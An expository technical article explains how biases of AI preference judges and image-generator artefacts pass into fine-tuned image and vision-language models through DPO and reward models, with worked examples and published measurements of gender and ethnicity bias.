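# Bias inheritance in AI-labelled preference data: how judge errors and image-generator artefacts reach fine-tuned models, and how to reduce them

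## How AI-labelled preference data is made

Bias inheritance is the transfer of a systematic error from the models that made or labelled training data to the model trained on it. It affects both image generators and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers fine-tune both kinds of model on preference data, which records which of two outputs is better. People used to label this data. Now another model, the judge, often does, and the images it compares often come from a text-to-image model, the generator. The fine-tuned model can then inherit both the judge's biases and the generator's visual defects.

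Suppose a team wants to improve its image generator. It has 10,000 pairs of generated images, each pair made from a single prompt. A VLM judge picks the better image in every pair, and the team fine-tunes the generator on these choices. Unlike the team's users, the judge slightly prefers saturated colours. In 2,000 of the pairs, the two images are equally good and differ only in saturation. Users would pick the more saturated image in 1,000 of these pairs. The judge picks it in 1,100, or 55%, a bias that nobody could detect from any single label.

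### Two pipelines

*Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) describes a large-scale example of AI-labelled preference data. The team took prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset of people's choices between generated images. They fed each prompt to several text-to-image models, including SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and generated 240,000 images in total. Five existing scoring models then compared the images for each prompt, and an image's final score was the share of comparisons it won. Finally, the team fine-tuned image generators on the resulting rankings.

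*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to the invented team's. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM with no special training on preferences. It labelled 3,750 of 5,000 image pairs, and the other 1,250 kept their human labels.

A longer route puts a reward model between the judge and the generator. The reward model learns from preference pairs to score single outputs, and the generator is then trained to produce outputs that score higher. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took about 80,000 pairs that people had already judged and used a large teacher VLM to add reasons and absolute scores. The teacher was told which image people had preferred and wrote a justification, which was kept only if the teacher could recover the human choice from that text alone. About 72% passed. The teacher then scored each image separately from 1 to 4 on qualities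 such as faithfulness to the prompt and physical plausibility. A smaller VLM learned to produce such critiques and scores without seeing the human choice, and its average score became the reward for tuning several image generators.

The second pipeline trains a VLM instead of an image generator. The prompt is an image with a question, the candidates are two written answers, and the label marks the better one. The benchmark *Lost in Translation* (2026) shows what a judge typically receives: the image, the question, both answers, and instructions to weigh correctness, completeness and clarity. The judge must also explain its choice.

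Some answer datasets are labelled without comparing the answers. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs on 180,000 pairs in which an automated process had produced a deliberately bad answer to serve as the rejected one, either by weakening the image in the prompt or by having a language model insert errors. The label follows from how the pair was built, so the model also learns from any patterns this process leaves in the rejected answers.

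The image that accompanies a pair of answers may be a photograph or the output of an image generator. If it is generated, its artefacts enter the VLM's training data as part of the question, even when both answers are sound and the judge picks the better one.

### From a choice to a training signal

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l (w for winner, l for loser). To learn from such pairs, developers need a link between choices and quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every output a hidden reward r and makes the choice depend only on the difference:

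P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The judge in the example picks the more saturated of two equally good images 55% of the time, as if the extra saturation added 0.2 units of quality.

A reward model estimates r from the pairs by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the data, so it learns to score winners above losers. Given enough of the judge's labels, it will also learn the 0.2. Reinforcement learning then pushes the generator towards high-scoring outputs, while a penalty of strength β keeps it near the starting model.

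Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can replace both stages. They used the fact that the best model under the penalised objective has a known form, in which the reward of an output can be read off from how much more probable the model has made it. Substituting that expression into Bradley–Terry gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

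L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

- E is the average over all preference pairs in the dataset.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to output y for prompt x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model.
- β sets the pull towards the reference model. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

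At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then makes the winner of a pair 1.5 times as probable as before and the loser 0.8 times as probable, the loss for that pair falls to 0.63 with β at 0.2, the value Qiu and colleagues used. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the step is larger for pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round. The formula has no term for why an output won, so an image that won on composition counts the same as one that won on saturation.

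Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Computing the probability that they produce a particular image is not feasible, so the diffusion version of DPO compares denoising errors instead. It adds noise to both images of a pair, at a randomly chosen stage of the process, and the model in training and its frozen copy each estimate that noise. The loss falls when the model in training improves on the frozen copy's estimate more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Over many pairs, the generator moves towards images that resemble the preferred ones. In the example, the preferred images are on average a little more saturated than the rejected ones, so the generator's images become more saturated too, and training can increase saturation more than one would expect from the judge's 55%.

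### Why AI labels replaced human ones

Teams use AI judges mainly because they are cheaper than human annotators. Pick-a-Pic v2 cost nearly $50,000 to collect, while Karthik and colleagues estimated that a synthetic dataset of similar size would cost about $200. For text, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents, including generation. Human-labelled datasets also become outdated. The images in Pick-a-Pic v2 are 512 pixels wide, while most newer generators produce images 1,024 pixels wide. A team with an AI judge can label new images whenever a better generator appears.

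Early results on text suggested that cheap AI labels need not produce worse models than human labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained language models on each kind of label. In summarisation, human evaluators preferred the AI-labelled model to a common baseline 71% of the time and the human-labelled model 73% of the time, a gap within statistical error. The researchers also describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, which means copying one model's behaviour into another. The reward model therefore copies the judge's mistakes as well as its skill.

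Banerjee and colleagues then held the budget fixed and found that synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget from $100 to $1,000. On helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, and on summarisation it never caught up. An AI judge scored the results, though, so a bias shared by AI judges would not have counted as a fault. Banerjee and colleagues checked this judge against two human annotators on 50 comparisons per task and found that it agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. A sample of 50 can expose a bad judge but is far too small to reveal a bias of five percentage points.

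### Three sources of error

Some errors come from the judge. For example, Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, found that a small VLM picked the first image it was shown in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance. A bias towards more saturated images is a similar error, but it depends on a property of the image instead of its position.

Other biases come from the image generator, even in datasets with human labels. One such dataset is Pick-a-Pic v2, whose 851,293 pairs show images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL, according to *FestDPO* (2026). If every candidate image for a prompt has the same waxy skin or the same stereotype of a nurse, even a perfect judge can't penalise it, because a preference label only records differences between candidates.

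The third source is the people whose choices trained an earlier reward model. The scoring models that Karthik and colleagues used as labellers had been trained to predict human preference, so they already reflected the tastes of the people who supplied those preferences. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which introduced a rival dataset, reported that the prompts behind one of those models, ImageReward, came from Discord channels with a strong bias towards certain styles. In the original Pick-a-Pic, prompts that recur more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the examples but only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. These findings describe what people were asked to judge, not how well they judged it. Still, a reward model trained on such data learns to predict a particular group's taste in particular kinds of picture, and a team that uses it as a judge inherits that taste even if it employs no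 human raters.

### Random noise and systematic bias

Errors from any of these sources can be random or systematic, and this distinction matters more than the error rate. *ROPO* (2024) gives the standard definition of random noise, in which each label is flipped with probability η regardless of what the pair contains. A systematic bias shifts labels in the same direction whenever some feature is present.

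The table compares two judges for the invented team. One copies the users' choices but flips 10% of them at random. The other adds 0.2 to the reward of the more saturated image. Each figure is the share of choices that go to the more saturated image.

| Pair | Users | Judge with 10% random flips | Judge with a saturation lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images equally good | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| More saturated image better by 1 unit | 73% | 68% | 77% |
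| Less saturated image better by 1 unit | 27% | 32% | 31% |

Random flips pull every figure towards 50%. They weaken the preference for the better image but don't reverse it, and they favour no colour. The lean pushes every figure up. The two judges are almost indistinguishable in the last row, so an overall agreement rate is little help in identifying the kind of error. Pham and colleagues found that their judge matched human choices on just over 80% of a held-out set of pairs. The disagreements on the remaining pairs could all be harmless random errors, or some could reflect a consistent preference.

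More data reduces the relative effect of chance, but not the judge's lean towards saturated images. Among the 2,000 evenly matched pairs, the lean adds 100 wins, while chance moves the count by about 45 either way. With 200,000 such pairs, the lean adds 10,000 wins and chance moves the count by about 450.

Asking the judge repeatedly does not remove its bias and can amplify it, because a majority vote averages out only the random variation between answers. Banerjee and colleagues took 32 votes per pair, in random order, and used the majority choice. Individual votes matched the majority about 90% of the time, but they caution that this consistency does not show agreement with people. If each vote on an evenly matched pair independently had a 55% chance of favouring the more saturated image, the majority of 32 would choose that image about 74% of the time, excluding ties.

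*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines bias more broadly, as any gap between the judge's probability of preferring an output and the human one. By that definition, the judge with random flips is also biased. This suits the paper's aim of correcting AI labels with human ones, but to trace what a trained model inherits, we need to know whether the gap follows a feature. As a rule of thumb, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". That is reasonable as a comparison, though the Discord prompts show that "low" does not mean none.

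### A risk that developers have named

Wang and colleagues list "Bias Inheritance" among the limitations of their reward model. They write that their source datasets carry the annotators' aesthetic preferences and cultural assumptions, and that the teacher VLM adds biases from its own pretraining. Their model may therefore systematically favour certain visual styles, demographics or types of content. As a separate limitation, they also warn that the smaller model inherits the teacher's blind spots, for example on culturally specific aesthetics.

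The authors state this risk but did not measure it. They say they have not carried out a comprehensive bias audit, and they urge users to test the model on diverse and under-represented content before deployment. They measured how often the reward model agrees with human choices and how far it raises generators' benchmark scores, but a reward model with a slight bias towards saturated colours could do well on both.

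## Why a judge's bias survives training and can grow

A judge's lean enters the training signal along with its sound judgements, and optimisation can then magnify it far beyond what the labels show.

### Random errors weaken the signal, a lean redirects it

Suppose users prefer image A to image B 80% of the time, and 10% of the labels flip at random. Unflipped labels favouring A make up 72% of the dataset (0.8 × 0.9), and flipped labels that originally favoured B add 2% (0.2 × 0.1), so the dataset records A as the preferred image 74% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between the images shrinks from ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, to ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05. A still has the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

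A weaker signal still reduces performance. *TUR-DPO* (2026) randomly flipped labels in a language model's training data and measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO's win rate fell from 58.7% with clean labels to 56.2% with 10% of them flipped, 47.6% with 20% and 42.1% with 30%.

Label flips that depend on a feature of the answers can do much more damage than random flips at the same rate. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a small language model on human preference pairs. With DPO, the model ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly when trained on clean labels and 62.3% when 10% of the labels were flipped at random. When the flips depended on length instead, so that shorter answers tended to win, a 10% rate reduced accuracy to 51.7%, close to guessing. Dr. DPO, a variant built to withstand noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO once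 the length-dependent flips reached 20%.

Collecting more labels reduces only the random part of labelling error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this point to human raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If most of the shifts are in the same direction, the reward model learns them even when the raters work independently. The paper has no data to confirm its hypothesis about raters, but the statistical point holds whatever causes the bias. A single AI judge is the extreme case, since there is no second rater with a different bias to offset its own.

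*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it compares how concentrated model outputs and human responses are. Part of the difference comes from limited data and imperfect optimisation, and can shrink as data grows. The rest is the distance between the human target and the optimum of the training objective, which can remain even with unlimited data. A judge's bias affects this second part because it shifts the optimum.

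Real image judges are biased. Pham and colleagues found systematic patterns in the prompts on which their VLM judge disagreed with people.

### From 60% of the choices to 96% of the images

How far a lean can grow follows from the known form of the best model under the penalised objective, the same form that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

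The ideal trained model π* gives each output a probability equal to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) states the same objective for diffusion models, so in the ideal case the formula also covers image generators.

The invented team's judge is now twice as biased. Between two equally good images, it picks the saturated one 60% of the time instead of 55%. Users are still indifferent to saturation. In this example, saturation is a yes-or-no feature, and 30% of the generator's images have it before training.

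1. The judge's choices imply a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405, in favour of saturated images.
2. The starting odds of a saturated image are 0.3/0.7, about 0.429.
3. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.405/β). Z(x) cancels, because it is the same for every image of a given prompt.
4. Dividing the new odds by one plus themselves gives the new share.

At β = 1, the multiplier is 1.5, which gives odds of 0.643 and a 39% share of saturated images. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5², or 2.25, which gives odds of 0.964 and a share of 49%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, which gives odds of 24.7 and a share of 96%.

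| Judge | Picks the saturated one of two equally good images | Share after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips only | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Weaker lean | 55% | 34% | 39% | 76% |
| Stronger lean | 60% | 39% | 49% | 96% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β for language models at 0.01 to 0.1. It derives the same two-outcome result and applies it to disagreement among people. If 80% of a population prefers one answer and both start equally likely, the ideal model at β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a slight preference between two synonyms would make the model use one of them almost always. At β = 0.01, a judge that picked saturated images only 51% of the time would raise their share from 30% to 96%.

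The same sharpening also corrects random noise. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels had diluted the preference to 74%, but at β = 0.1 it becomes 99.997%, close to what clean labels would have given. Slocum and colleagues compare this to a majority vote and suggest it may be one reason some overweighting of majority preferences improves performance on noisy data. A team that lowers β because its labels are noisy may therefore see better results while also amplifying any bias in those labels.

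The result also depends on how often the model showed the feature before training. According to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), the trained share at β = 1 matches the labellers' preference only if the model starts at 50%. If it starts at 30% and the judge prefers the feature 60% of the time, the trained share is 39%. A trained model can therefore show a feature less often than the judge picks it, even though training made the feature more common.

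These β values apply to the ideal formula and do not carry over to the settings of image-training software, because the denoising errors in a diffusion model's loss have a different scale from log-probabilities. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), for example, used a β of 100 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6,000 for SDXL.

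The calculation makes the idealised assumptions that the labels reveal the judge's preferences exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the generator can change saturation without changing anything else. Image quality can vary widely if it has the same distribution in saturated and unsaturated images and enters the reward as a separate additive term. Its contribution then multiplies both groups by the same factor and cancels.

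DPO can also overshoot what the formula predicts. If a dataset holds one label per pair, each pair looks like a 100% preference, which implies an infinite reward gap. The model can recover the judge's 60% preference only by generalising across many pairs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) recounts the argument that with deterministic or nearly deterministic labels, DPO overfits and the pull towards the starting model loses its effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the problem partly to the lack of a reward model, since training one would have restrained the overfitting. How far a real generator overshoots depends on how long it trains and how well it can memorise pairs.

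### Which features grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general result. They study why language models come to agree with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. Their β is the inverse of the one in the DPO loss, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimisation. In the DPO convention, their theorem reads:

E_new[g] − E_start[g] = Cov_start(g, exp(r/β)) / E_start[exp(r/β)]

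Here g is any bounded measure of an output, such as 1 for a saturated image and 0 for any other. E_start and E_new are averages over the outputs of the starting model and the ideal trained model for one prompt, and Cov_start is the covariance under the starting model. Because the denominator is always positive, a feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's outputs.

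The proof starts from the formula for the ideal model, which gives the new average of g as E_start[g · exp(r/β)] divided by E_start[exp(r/β)]. The change in the average is this fraction minus the old average, E_start[g]. When both terms are put over the common denominator, the numerator is the average of the product of g and exp(r/β) minus the product of their averages, which is their covariance.

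The theorem requires only that g is bounded and that the reward gives a finite denominator, so it isn't limited to agreement, text or human labellers. The labeller affects the result only through r, so the theorem applies equally when the feature is saturation and the judge is a VLM. Changing the labeller replaces one reward with another, and whether a feature grows then depends on the new judge's biases. This also holds for AI feedback, which Shapira and colleagues suggest could avoid inheriting annotators' biases.

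For a feature that is either present or absent, the theorem takes a two-group form:

change in share = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / E_start[exp(r/β)]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the starting shares with and without the feature, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) within each group. In the running example, with β = 1 and a reward of zero for unsaturated images, m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1, so the denominator is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. The share rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points, from 30% to 39% as before.

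When optimisation is weak (large β), exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in share is roughly Cov_start(g, r)/β. Whether the share rises or falls then depends only on which group has the higher average reward. In the example, this approximation gives a change of 8.5 points at β = 1, compared with the exact value of 9.1. At β = 0.1 it gives 85 points, which would bring the share to 115%, so the approximation fails when optimisation is strong.

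The average reward gap comes from the labels, and only from comparisons between an output with the feature and one without it. Comparing two equally saturated images, for example, doesn't show how much the judge values saturation. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the judge's choices, the gap equals the average log-odds that the judge prefers the output with the feature in these mixed comparisons. The gap can be negative even if the judge usually prefers the output with the feature, because a few strong preferences against it can outweigh many weak preferences for it.

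A related result covers best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N candidates from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward:

E_best-of-N[g] − E_start[g] = N · Cov_start(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's outputs whose reward is no higher than the given output's. The formula depends on the rank of the rewards, not the size of the gaps between them. If rewards differ only because of saturation and ties break at random, the best of four images has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of being saturated, and the best of ten has a 97% chance. A judge with a 51% lean would produce the same figures as one with a 60% lean, as long as the reward model learned which way the judge leans. When images also differ in quality, a small lean changes the choice only if the top candidates are close.

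Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a biased judge's labels can shift a student model's preferences even when the compared texts show no trace of the bias.

### When the bias does not grow

Under the ideal formula, a feature that is absent at the start, or already universal, can't become more common, because p₁ · p₀ is zero. If it is nearly absent or nearly universal, the change is usually tiny. At β = 1, a starting share of 0.1% rises only to 0.15%. Stronger optimisation can make a rare feature much more common. At β = 0.1, the same 0.1% becomes 5.5%, enough for users to notice. A feature that starts at 99% can rise by at most one percentage point.

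The bias also fails to grow if the feature goes with poor quality. Suppose users rate saturated images half a unit worse on average, with the same spread of quality as the others. The judge's lean of 0.405 offsets most of this, leaving a net gap of about −0.095. At β = 0.1, the saturated share then falls from 30% to 14%, whereas an unbiased judge would have reduced it to 0.3%. The model has inherited the bias even though the feature became rarer, and comparing it only with the starting model would miss this.

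With strong optimisation, rare outputs with extreme rewards can outweigh the averages. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. In a numerical version, every saturated image has a reward of 1, while unsaturated images have a reward of 0, except for one in a hundred that is outstanding and has a reward of 5. Saturated images are better on average, and their share rises from 30% to 39% at β = 2. Lower values of β mean stronger optimisation, and the share is only 32% at β = 1 and falls to 1.4% at β = 0.5, where the outstanding images dominate. A few saturated images with very high scores can likewise increase saturation even if the average saturated image scores poorly. A small gap measured under light training is therefore not enough to predict the effect of heavier training.

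Finally, training may stop before the bias has had its full effect. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a run in which a reward model's score kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated from about step 160. Stopping earlier would have avoided the worst of the over-saturation.

A very small β can have a similar effect by accident. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models practical training as stopping once the updates for a pair fall below a tolerance τ. The gap that DPO opens between the winner's and the loser's log-probability ratios is then:

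Δ = (1/β) · ln(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ

With τ at 0.01, the gap is 4.6 at β = 1 and 22 at β = 0.1, but zero at β = 0.02. Below β = 0.02, even the first updates are too small to have much effect, so the model barely moves from its starting point. In a finite run, lowering β strengthens optimisation only up to a point, so a small β in a training configuration does not prove that the bias grew.

### Repeated rounds compound the lean

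Many teams train in rounds. In each round, they generate new images with the latest model, have the judge label them and train again. If each round takes the latest model as its reference, the multipliers accumulate. The first round gives π_ref · exp(r/β), up to rescaling. A second round with the same judge multiplies by exp(r/β) again, which gives π_ref · exp(2r/β). If every round converges, the optimum after i rounds is the same as for a single round at β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this equivalence, but in its experiments resetting the reference performed better than lowering β to match, so the two methods can produce different models in practice.

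In the running example, each cautious round at β = 1 raises the saturated share by too little to look alarming, but the increases add up. The share rises from 30% to 39% after one round, 49% after two, 59% after three and 96% after ten.

Bias can compound without preference pairs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a generator that repeatedly retrains on only the images that someone picked from its output, for example when users choose one of several pictures. If each choice is among very many candidates, t rounds of retraining are equivalent to one round of penalised optimisation at β = 1/t.

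The saturated share grows more slowly when the judge chooses between only two candidates. With the 60% judge, a share s grows by 0.2 · s · (1 − s) per round, so it reaches 34% after one round and 76% after ten. Mixing some of the original data back in every round limits the growth further. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution. Under their many-candidate formula, the saturated share would level off at 40% with a half-and-half mix.

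Experiments with language models suggest that whether a trait grows over repeated training depends heavily on which model each round starts from. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran DPO repeatedly, each time labelling the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's answers as rejected. When the weights carried over between rounds, some traits grew steadily, in some runs to an extreme. When every round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. Traits grew in only one restarted configuration, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second round. The experiment used no judge, so it tests compounding but not the transfer of a judge's bias.

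More rounds can also reduce errors if the new labels are reliable. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated training with labels from a gold-standard reward model, which was treated as the truth. The trained models exploited errors in the learned reward less with each round because fresh labels corrected those errors, though the gains levelled off after three rounds. Restarting from the base model was again the most robust choice. New labels from a biased judge don't correct its bias, because they repeat it in every batch.

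*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case where such an error misdirected an optimisation loop. The loop rewrote an AI agent's instructions, without changing the model's weights, to raise a judge's score. A bug had inverted a label, so the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses counted as false alarms. The loop then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

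## What has been measured in trained models

Several studies have traced a bias from labels or reward models into a model's outputs. It is harder to show that a particular judge or generator introduced the bias, because that requires comparing training runs that differ only in the judge or only in the generator. For image models, nearly all the published evidence concerns how bias is passed on rather than where it originated.

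### Gender from preference data to video

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, measured gender and ethnicity in preference datasets, in reward models trained on them, and in a video generator tuned with those reward models. They used two human-labelled datasets, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 (the dataset behind Human Preference Score v2).

The team looked at pairs of images in the datasets in which one showed a man and the other a woman doing the same activity, such as baking or reading. In HPDv2, raters tended to choose the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they tended to choose the woman for 11 of 18. Coin tosses would produce a majority at least that large about 4% of the time for HPDv2 and 24% of the time for Pick-a-Pic, so only the HPDv2 result is much evidence of bias.

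To test the reward models, the team used FLUX, a text-to-image model, to generate images of men and women, with 100 images per prompt. Each reward model scored the images against a prompt that left gender out, such as "an East Asian person is baking". The bias is the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations. All the reward models started from CLIP, a general model that matches images to text. CLIP had a slight bias towards women (−0.07). HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, had a strong bias towards men (+0.60). PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, had a bias close to CLIP's (−0.12). HPSv2.1 had a bias of −0.10, but its training data is unreleased, so nobody can trace that bias to particular labels.

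The team then tuned the same video generator separately with each reward model, adjusting the generator's weights so that its frames scored higher on that model. Before and after tuning, they generated ten videos for each of 294 prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender. Three VLMs classified the gender and ethnicity of the people in the videos by majority vote. On a sample of 400 videos, the vote's correlation with human judgements was 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

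Before training with a reward model, 90% of the people in the generator's videos were men. Training with HPSv2.0 raised this to 96%, while HPSv2.1 lowered it to 61% and PickScore to 69%. In each case, the generator moved in the direction of the reward model's bias. For HPSv2.0, the bias can be traced from human choices to the finished videos.

### Reversing the labels

The results of these comparisons could have other explanations, because the three reward models differ in much more than gender bias. An experiment in the same paper comes closest to causal evidence. Cai and colleagues built two datasets from the same 2.94 million pairs of generated images. Each pair showed a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. One dataset always labelled the image of the man as preferred, and the other always chose the woman. The team added about 540,000 pairs from HPDv2 to each dataset,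 trained a separate reward model on each, and used each model to tune the video generator.

The table gives the gender bias of all five reward models and the share of men in the videos after training. The shares are converted from the paper's bias scores.

| Reward model | Bias towards men, in standard deviations | Men in the videos after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | – | 90% |
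| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained on pairs where the man always won | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained on pairs where the woman always won | −0.74 | 65% |

The two purpose-built datasets differed only in which image won, so the 33-point gap between the resulting video models is strong evidence that the labels caused it. Measured in odds, the two shifts were about the same size. The odds of a man started at roughly 9 to 1, and training multiplied them by about five in one model and divided them by about five in the other. The share of men rose by only 8 points in the first model but fell by 25 in the second, mostly because a share of 90% has little room to rise.

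Neither dataset was balanced. Cai and colleagues chose not to train a gender-neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the generator's bias towards men. The ideal formula for penalised training instead predicts that a neutral reward would leave the share of men at 90%, if gender were unrelated to anything else the reward measured. Under either prediction, balanced labels would not have corrected the generator, whereas labels biased towards women brought it closer to parity.

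The direction of a reward model's bias predicted the direction of the shift in all five cases, but the size of the bias was a poor predictor of the size of the shift. HPSv2.1 had a far smaller measured bias than the reward model built to favour women, yet it shifted the generator slightly further. One likely reason is that the team measured bias on still images from FLUX, whereas the covariance theorem concerns the outputs of the model being trained. A reward model can also favour something that correlates with gender in those outputs, such as a type of clothing or setting.

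Such effects are hard to trace without a controlled comparison. InstructVideo, a publicly released video model tuned with HPSv2.0, showed men more often than its base model did, as expected. T2V-Turbo, another public video model, also showed men more often than its base model, even though one of its reward models, HPSv2.1, had the opposite effect in the controlled experiment. T2V-Turbo was also trained with two other reward models, and either could have outweighed the effect of HPSv2.1.

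The intervention tests whether bias in the labels passes through a reward model to a generator. It does not show that AI judges have this bias, because a fixed rule assigned the labels. The rule was also completely one-sided, so the intervention cannot show how much of a slight bias, like that of the invented team's judge, would reach a trained model.

### Ethnicity: a misleading score

In the same study's ethnicity results, White people accounted for 43% of the preferences measured in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. These figures also depend on how often each group appears in the images, so they do not isolate the raters' preferences. On the FLUX images, the reward models treated the seven ethnic groups almost equally. Their diversity index was between 0.847 and 0.849, where 0.857 would mean perfectly equal treatment.

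Cai and colleagues report that the video generator's over-representation score for White people fell from 0.64 to 0.37 after training with HPSv2.0. They define this score as a group's share of the videos minus one-seventh, the share it would have if all seven groups appeared equally often. Some published scores for other groups are below −1/7, the lowest value this definition allows. The scores do fit if the baseline is one divided by the number of groups that appeared at all. That baseline rises when a group disappears, which makes the remaining groups look less over-represented.

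With that baseline, the published scores convert to whole numbers of videos. White people appeared in 374 of 420 videos before training, and in 364 after training with HPSv2.0, 390 with HPSv2.1 and 371 with PickScore. Their share stayed between 87% and 93%. The apparent improvement under HPSv2.0 arose mainly because Black and East Asian people disappeared from the sample, leaving only White and Middle Eastern people.

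Cai and colleagues suggest that the video generators inherited their original bias towards men from the text-to-image models they were built on, before any preference tuning. In WebVid-10M, a video dataset used to train such generators, women slightly outnumbered men in clips showing the verbs tested, yet the unaligned generators showed mostly men.

### Steering images without training

A reward model can also steer a generator whose weights stay fixed. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with three fast image generators by changing only the random noise from which an image starts. The generator produces an image, the reward model scores it, and the method adjusts the noise to raise the score. After many repetitions, the image shows what the reward model favours.

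The first test used prompts that named a person's race and gender, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". An automatic classifier checked each image for sexual content before and after optimisation. Under PickScore, the share of flagged images rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Visible skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. None of this had been requested, so optimisation was raising the reward score by changing the person as well as the quality of the picture.

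In a second test, the team examined whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race. They searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the neutral prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised the noise and classified the person again by comparing the image with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. With both HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of images of Black people were reclassified as White. Among all non-White people, the figure was 89% with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. People first classified as White almost always remained so.

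The generator itself could explain part of this. These generators rarely show diverse people from neutral prompts, so Abdel Magid and colleagues had to search for starting noise that produced them. Almost any change to that noise might return the image to the generator's usual kind of person. But when they ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score, non-White people mostly remained non-White. This supports the view that the reward model drives the change, although the generator's bias may make it easier.

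The team also scored sets of images in which the people differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, the gender gap in scores tended to follow the share of women in each job in US labour statistics. The sets are imperfect counterfactuals because the images also differ in details such as earrings or background.

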